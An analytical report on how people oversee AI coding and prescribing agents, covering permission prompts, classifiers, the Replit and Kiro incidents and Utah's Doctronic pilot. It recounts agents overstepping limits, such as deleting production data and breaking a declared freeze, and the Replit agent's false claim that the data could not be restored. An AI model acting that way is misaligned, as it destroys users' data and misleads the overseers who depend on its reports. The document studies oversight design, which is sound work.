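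Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts involved had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action on local files, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

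Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. Manual sessions had the higher share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. As a hypothetical example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurs in 63 sessions in each mode. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not give the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions that would rule this out.

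Users also chose their own mode. A developer who switches to manual approval because she is about to change a production database has more opportunity to cause severe harm than one who lets the agent tidy up a hobby project. Such choices would make manual approval look worse than it is. The model that graded the sessions may have made mistakes, and Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. A fair test would assign users to a mode at random and count harm in all their sessions.

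The tester study and the session data have different weaknesses, but both indicate that manual approval offers less protection than its status as the cautious default suggests. The tester study is stronger evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands. Neither shows that careful review by someone who knows the system is useless, and Anthropic says its own classifier is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

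### What users do as they gain experience

Before auto mode existed, Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

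Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In this report's terms, these users act less as approvers and more as correctors.

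The rise has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. A user in manual mode can refuse a bad command at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to stop it, so some of the rise may just be interruptions replacing refusals. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months was an unusually heavy user and may have differed from the others from the beginning. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both rates are low, with even experienced users interrupting fewer than 10% of turns.

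A good part of what looks like correction when users interrupt Claude is a contribution of knowledge. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the requirements had changed.

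Claude Code also stops on its own. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. It offers a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, tries to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and asks for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment.

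Auto mode may weaken this exchange. According to the documentation, it encourages Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. The classifier can block a dangerous action, but it can't supply the user's preference between two acceptable designs. If the agent asks less, users have fewer chances to contribute such knowledge before it does the work.

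The study also bears on the first two links of the loop, from reliability to trust and from trust to use. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, rising smoothly without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users is one cause, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements. But it did not measure trust separately, and some users may have turned off the prompts because they were tired of clicking.

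In Anthropic's data on its own employees, the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures suggest rising reliability, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Newer models and changes to the product could explain the gain, and the figures don't link it to data from earlier use.

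Anthropic concludes that governments should not require human approval of every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants governments to ask instead whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach.

### When a permission prompt is worth showing

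Without a permission prompt, the expected loss from an action is the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. With a prompt, the reviewer removes part of that loss, and the part equals the catch rate. Each prompt also costs something, mainly the user's time. So a prompt is worth showing if

chance of harm × size of harm × catch rate > cost of asking

Suppose that it takes a developer ten seconds to deal with a prompt and that her time costs $90 an hour. Asking then costs $0.25. The chances and sizes of harm below are invented, while the catch rate of 13.6% comes from the tester study:

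| | Routine command | Deletion in a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Size of harm | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm without a prompt | $1 | $1,000 |
| Harm prevented at a 13.6% catch rate | $0.14 | $136 |
| Cost of asking | $0.25 | $0.25 |

The prompt for the routine command costs more than it saves. Even a reviewer at the testers' early rate of 17% would save only $0.17. The prompt for the deletion is easily worth its cost, even with the same inattentive reviewer, because the potential loss is so large. Agents have deleted live data, as one did at Replit.

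A classifier leaves less harm for the developer to prevent. If it stops 89% of harmful actions and she catches 5% of the rest, as the testers did, the prompt for the routine command prevents less than one cent of harm, while the prompt for the deletion still prevents almost $6. If she instead spends five minutes on the deletion, at a cost of $7.50, and this raises her catch rate on what the classifier missed to 80%, she would prevent about $88 of expected harm. On these assumptions, a few careful reviews prevent far more harm than many quick ones.

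Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some customers do, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of interviews on Anthropic's website. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and how catastrophic they would be. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews what Claude writes about colleagues' code before it goes out, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

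The Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, had earlier built a prototype that followed the rule quite closely. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a human. He dropped the prototype when auto mode appeared. Auto mode differs in that its classifier normally blocks the actions it flags and leaves the agent to find another way, so the human may never consider them. This saves her attention but gives her fewer chances to say that she wanted the action.

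The rule is hard to apply. Nobody knows exactly how likely a particular command is to do harm, and any estimate of the harm should include losses to customers, which a developer in a hurry may ignore. Prompts also have drawbacks beyond the ten seconds spent reading them. An agent that waits overnight for an answer gets nothing done until morning, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the old default. Each prompt may also make the user less attentive to the next one, an effect the table leaves out.

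### How more prompts can lower total protection

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to study this last drawback. An automated guard gives each action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action through if the score is below a threshold and otherwise asks a human, so a lower threshold produces more requests. The test set has 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand, 83 of which need human approval or should not happen at all.

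The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

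If a few dangerous actions are scattered at random among 100 actions and the guard asks about all 100, this reviewer catches about 56% of the dangerous ones on average. If the guard asks about only 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among those 25 but none that the guard let through. Asking about 25 is therefore safer if they include more than 56% of the dangerous actions. A guard that chose at random would include only about 25% of them, so asking about all 100 would be better.

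In Turan's simulation the guard was good enough for selective asking to win. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
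| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions get through when the guard requests approval too rarely, because they run without review, or too often, because the reviewer approves them without noticing. Total protection is greatest somewhere in between, and a reviewer with more capacity can usefully handle more requests.

Turan states that this is a model, not a study of human reviewers. The outcome follows from the assumption that a reviewer becomes less reliable with every request beyond their capacity. If reviewers never tired, asking about every action would be safest. The model also does not let reviewers recover after a break, and all its results come from the same small set of actions, which Turan chose to be difficult.

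The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell as prompts accumulated, which gives the assumption some support. But the testers started at about 17%, while the simulated reviewer starts at 100%, so asking people like them less often would not be enough to make review reliable. It could still make a large difference to whether a particular dangerous command is stopped. At the rates Anthropic measured, testers were less than a third as likely to stop one after 50 prompts as they were early in the session.

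Choosing which actions to ask about also requires deciding what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from the perspective of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one 45. These opinions were also simulated, but they suggest that with a single threshold, some users would get many requests they consider pointless, while others would not be asked about actions they wanted to see.

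## Changes to live systems: the Replit deletion and the Amazon outage

The production system is the version of a program that customers use. Mistakes there do the most harm, so companies usually want a person to approve risky changes to it first. In two incidents in 2025, coding agents made such changes without that approval. A customer of the software company Replit had told the agent to wait, but nothing stopped it from going ahead. At Amazon, access controls should have limited what an engineer and his tools could do, but they allowed more than the company expected.

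### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

Replit sells a "vibe coding" service, in which the user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about his progress. On 17 July he called it the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had spent more than $600 on top of his subscription in three and a half days.

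Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in production should change. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reported. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the production database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Lemkin had made himself the approver only in his written instructions, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible".

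When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A language model generates such an explanation the same way it generates other text, so the reply is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier version, but he tried it and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

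Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases. The company also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. These measures can reduce harm even if the model ignores instructions as often as before. Any gain in reliability would come from engineers rebuilding the software around the model, not from the usage data in the trust-usage-data loop.

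Lemkin's use of the agent also fits the loop poorly. His spending rose before he had much evidence that the agent was reliable, and he went back to it, less enthusiastically, the day after he reported the deletion. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they spend, was interrupted in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes before the interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. Amazon published a rebuttal, and an AWS spokesperson later gave GeekWire more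 details about a second incident.

| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours | A brief interruption hit one service in one of 39 regions |
| Permissions | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
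| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's consent, which AWS would normally require | Kiro requests authorisation by default, and users configure what it can do |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening, and the outage was foreseeable | A user misconfigured the access controls, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Second incident | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, played a part in another outage | The second event happened outside AWS |

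An environment here is the set of machines, services and settings that a program runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one can be a sensible repair for a test copy, but customers of a live system have no service until the rebuild finishes. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt an environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Neither account mentions lost data, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

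Both accounts say the engineer's access was too broad or lacked a check, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. They disagree mainly about whether to call AI a cause. Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. The role would have given an engineer working by hand the same access, but that engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live service. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published statements include no error rates.

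It is also unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer before it acted. If it did, the approver was probably the same person who had assigned the task. Anthropic's tester study suggests that people who answer such prompts stop few dangerous commands. A second reviewer might have known that the environment was live, or at least asked. But The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer" under the new rule, or whether the rule covers production access for agents.

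Developers elsewhere often skip review too, and their use of AI code is likewise a poor measure of their trust in it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. Although 96% of them did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

### The reported sign-off rule at Amazon's shop

In March 2026 Amazon faced similar questions about its retail website. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one, shoppers could not check out for six hours. An internal document initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting about them.

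The press also reported a new approval rule. According to an email from Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell, discussed in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

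A Business Insider report carried by NDTV described a broader rule. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems would have to get two people to review each change and record the change in an approval tool. This report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. The earlier report that AI-assisted work specifically required senior sign-off remains in dispute.

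The largest loss Business Insider reported was 6.3 million orders on 5 March, after a production change that had not gone through Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. Business Insider does not connect this change with AI. Evidently an engineer could deploy a change without going through that process, much as Replit's agent could act during a freeze.

Approval would have been less certain to help in the incident that did involve an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki's writers were the knowledge contributors in this case. Tighter permissions for the tool would have changed nothing because the engineer acted on the advice himself, and a reviewer who relied on the same wiki might have agreed with him. Amazon responded by updating its internal guidance.

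### Instructions and enforced permissions

An instruction such as "change nothing without my consent" is text in the model's context, and the model may fail to follow it. Repeating the instruction doesn't block the agent from making changes. In a video about the agent's errors, Lemkin said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something.

A permission is enforced outside the model. Suppose the online shop's server agent sends a command to delete a backup. The storage system looks up what the agent's account may do and refuses the command if deletion is not on the list. It does so whether the model forgot the rule, misunderstood it or followed malicious text, whereas an instruction to wait works only if the model follows it.

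A boundary between an agent and a live system protects the system only if someone has set it correctly. Replit had no effective boundary between the agent and the live data, while Amazon had access controls but had configured them too loosely.

**Least privilege** means giving an account only the access that its job requires. The shop's agent could be allowed to restart programs and list old backups, but not to delete backups. At AWS, Kiro could have worked under its own account with less access. But someone has to work out in advance what each job needs, and an agent with too little access gets stuck.

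Separate test and production environments let an agent make mistakes on a copy. The separation has to apply to the agent's access as well as to the labels it reads. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could no longer distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev had given no instruction to freeze anything, and even an obedient agent could have made this error, but using an account without access to production would have prevented it.

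**Two-person approval** stops one hurried or mistaken person from making a dangerous change alone. The system must refuse the change until it has a valid approval from someone else, because a rule in a handbook can't block it. The second person adds little if they approve the change because they trust the first.

**Reversible actions** limit the damage when the other measures fail. The storage system could hide a deleted backup for 30 days before erasing it, as long as the agent cannot shorten the delay. Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback, and Grigorev recovered his with help from AWS support. But restoring a database does not bring back the orders that a shop lost during the outage.

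### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

These measures still leave the question of which actions a person should see. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of the company's guidance for customers who build agents, sorts actions into three tiers. The examples in the last column apply them to the shop:

| Tier | AWS's criterion | What happens | Example |
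|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts | Restart one program that hangs |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts and the operator is aware | Add machines before a busy hour |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for explicit consent | Delete old backups |

AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces before an action can run. If no reviewer answers in time, the request should go to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default. By these criteria, both the Replit deletion and the one the press attributed to Kiro would have required approval.

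It is harder to decide how risky an action is. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could use that content to make a dangerous action look harmless. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision. Claude Code's auto mode relies more on a model's judgement.

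Fixed rules can miss context. Restarting a server is reversible, but restarting every payment server mid-afternoon stops sales. AWS therefore suggests combining the type of action with signals such as its frequency and the time of day. A rule could let the shop's agent restart one payment server but require approval for a second restart within ten minutes.

AWS's guidance is less consistent about small changes. Its tier system lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, but in its security guidance AWS suggests one reviewer even for low-risk actions that change something. A coding agent makes many such changes, so reviewing each one could lead to the "rubber-stamp approvals" that AWS warns about. As a partial remedy, AWS suggests letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as a specific command on a specific resource. It advises against approving a whole type of operation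 this way, and would either exclude higher-risk operations from standing approval or have reviewers reconfirm them periodically.

AWS recommends that reviewers also receive the agent's reasoning, its history of actions and an impact assessment. The Replit case is a reason to get the impact assessment from a source other than the agent. A user may give up on recoverable data if the agent wrongly says a deletion is irreversible, and a reviewer may approve a permanent loss if the agent makes the opposite mistake. The storage system can report which backups exist. AWS offers no measurements of how well its tiers work, and it sells the products it recommends for enforcing them.

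### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports rarely include the number of similar actions that went well. Suppose one agent causes four reported deletions in a million database changes, while another causes one in 10,000. The second agent is 25 times as likely to cause a deletion with each change, even though it has a quarter as many reported incidents.

Cases where approval worked are even harder to find. If an engineer refuses a dangerous deletion, the database stays up and there is usually nothing to report. A collection of incidents therefore contains the approvals that failed or never happened, and is little help in estimating how often approval works. Even where approval was missing, a reviewer might not have stopped the change.

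Publicity also affects which cases people hear about. Lemkin posted about the deletion himself, while the Kiro incident became widely known two months after it happened because employees spoke to a newspaper. Incident records can repeat disputed claims. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, counts at least two AWS outages and attributes them to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. The press account linked the second outage to Q Developer, and Amazon denies that the second incident affected AWS.

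AWS advises companies to record every approval decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. A company could use such a log to count how many requests people refused and how many actions ran without review. To calculate a catch rate, it would also need to find out which changes were dangerous.

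## Prescription renewals in Utah: moving authority from doctor to AI in stages

Someone who has taken the same blood-pressure pill for years still needs a doctor or another licensed prescriber to renew the prescription from time to time. In January 2026, Utah announced that residents could ask an AI agent for these renewals instead. The startup Doctronic runs the agent and charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

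At first, a doctor must approve every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the agent performs well, doctors will check its decisions afterwards, and later only a sample of them. A state office decides when each change happens and has published the plan and some of the results.

### The agreement between Utah and Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can suspend certain rules for companies that want to test AI products under supervision. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft. As long as Doctronic keeps to these terms, state regulators will not penalise it for letting an AI authorise renewals.

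A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor.
3. It asks the patient about the illness, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and whether the drug still works.
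4. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates.

The agent's world model consists of written records and answers about one patient. The agent must escalate any case that falls outside medical guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

About 190 drugs are eligible, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances and injections, and the agent may not start a new drug or change a dose. Before launch, doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the list and recommended removing several riskier drugs, and Doctronic removed them. These reviewers acted as knowledge contributors, much like the facility managers who wrote constraints for cooling systems.

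The agreement then moves authority in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do | Their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | Approvers |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Review every decision afterwards | Correctors |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month | Correctors, for the sampled cases |

The agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients, whatever medication they take. Becker's Hospital Review incorrectly reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Since the agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, a separate quota for each would have required more than 2,000 reviews before any renewal went out without a doctor's approval.

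Accounts of Phase Two differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have changed it, or the article may mistakenly describe Phase Three.

In Phase One the doctor has authority over each renewal, and in the later phases the agent has it. The state keeps authority over this transfer and can end the agreement at any time. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but not what results are needed to move to the next phase.

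Seven months after the announcement, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One. The agreement runs for 12 months from the last signature, on 24 October 2025, so the pilot would need an extension to continue beyond late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

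The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number, so nobody can calculate a margin of error from its figures. To make the percentages easier to follow, the table applies them to an invented total of 250 cases:

| | Share | Cases out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 164 |
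| First doctor wanted more information | 9% of recommendations | 16 |
| Agent escalated | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| Doctor considered the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 48 |
| Doctor considered it too cautious | 31% of escalations | 22 |

A higher figure of 97% also circulated. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) correctly described it as the share of recommended renewals with which at least one of two doctors agreed. It does not measure the share of renewals that were medically appropriate. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed that request and usually considered it unnecessary. In the example, the second doctor would have cleared about 11 of the 16 disputed renewals, raising the total from 164 to 175.

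This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because a second doctor examined the first doctor's objections but not the approvals. If a second doctor had also checked the 164 approvals and wanted more information in eight of them, both doctors would have supported 156 of the 180 renewals, or 87%. The 91% figure is better for judging the agent because it counts every first review in the same way.

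The state told the licensing board that the reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. The state's slides, *Healthcare AI*, include no numbers for this comparison. A fair comparison would need two doctors to judge the same cases independently, including the easy ones.

A doctor might request more information about a renewal that would have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors from none to "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers had found ways a user might manipulate the system, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

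Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Many patients returned almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. They may have had several prescriptions about to run out, so the repeat use doesn't necessarily show that they trusted the system.

### What 250 reviewed patients can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not occur in so few cases. If the chance of a serious error is *p* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

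(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for it gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Reviewed cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Even if Phase One turned up no serious errors, the true rate could therefore be as high as 12 per 1,000 renewals, or 1,200 a year at 100,000 renewals a year. It could also be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. Finding no serious errors in Phase Two would be much stronger evidence, but in that phase a patient might already have taken the drug by the time a doctor found an error.

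These bounds apply only if later cases resemble the reviewed ones. If 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. If only five of them took a blood thinner and all five renewals were sound, the upper bound for blood thinners would be 45%. A quota for each drug class would have partly solved this problem. Later patients may also be sicker than the first ones, or worse at describing their symptoms.

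The software must stay the same as well, but Doctronic has already discussed changing it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some escalations too cautious. Those escalations made up about 9% of all cases. If the agent approved all of them and nothing else changed, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%.

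But the agent can't identify unnecessary escalations with certainty. A less cautious version would probably also approve some of the 19% of cases in which doctors agreed that it should escalate. The earlier reviews contain no approvals of this kind, so a clean record for the old version would provide little evidence about them. The last link of the trust-usage-data loop is therefore a problem for the regulator, because if Doctronic uses the reviews to change the agent, they no longer describe the agent in use.

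The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, the upper bound becomes 3/(*n* × *c*). With a catch rate of 50%, if doctors find no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper bound is 2.4% instead of 1.2%. The five-month results include no catch rate.

In Phase Three, doctors will see very few of the errors. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes two serious errors. A random 5% sample has about a 90% chance of missing both, and a 10% sample about an 81% chance. Over many months, such samples can reveal a rise in the error rate, but they protect few individual patients.

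### Whether agreement means that the agent was right

The doctors in Phase One review the agent's recommendation using the information the agent gathered. A doctor can therefore agree with the agent because both lack the same fact.

A patient's electronic health record may contain laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. Surescripts does not reliably provide these, according to a 6 May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). For example, a patient who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since starting it, which can make the drug risky. If she doesn't mention the diagnosis, the agent may recommend renewal, and the reviewer has no reason to object. Her own doctor might have known about it, just as the engineer in the opening example knew about the auditors.

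Automation bias is a second reason to be careful with agreement rates. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half the cases came with errors the researchers had planted in the advice, but only for one randomly assigned group. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with correct advice.

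Even trained doctors did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. The trial also tested diagnosis, which is harder than most renewals.

Seeing the AI's answer first is not always harmful. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, so following it was usually a good idea. A tendency among doctors to move towards the AI's answer, right or wrong, could explain the results of both trials.

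The doctor's review in Phase One is meant both to protect patients and to measure the agent's performance. It protects patients if it stops some bad renewals, but it measures the agent only if the doctor judges independently enough to reveal the agent's mistakes. When a doctor follows the agent, the agreement rate rises without any renewal becoming safer.

An older meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), suggests that adding a human doesn't necessarily improve decisions. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to gain when the human was better than the AI at the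 task and to lose when the AI was better.

Most of these experiments predate current language models, but the later trial by Everett and colleagues is consistent with them, since clinicians with AI did not beat the AI alone. The finding is still a weak argument for skipping Phase One, because Utah doesn't yet know whether the agent or the doctor is better at renewals and needs reviews to find out.

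Doctors may also lose skill as they rely on AI, as Bainbridge predicted for operators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

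The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from judging whether a prescription is still suitable. But the result matters for Phase Three, when doctors will review few routine renewals while continuing to receive the escalated cases, which are likely to be harder.

Utah could get better measurements from the same number of reviews. In a random sample of cases, a doctor with the full health record could decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. This would show how often an independent doctor agrees with the agent. The state could also plant known errors among the renewals, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pharmacy.

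### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the agreement only after the agent was available to patients. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires reassessing the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, it argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objected to letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

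The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the results and future proposals.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that current patients are in danger, but not to the objection to Phases Two and Three, when renewals no longer need a doctor's approval. For those phases, the state relies on the evidence from Phase One, which has the limits described above.

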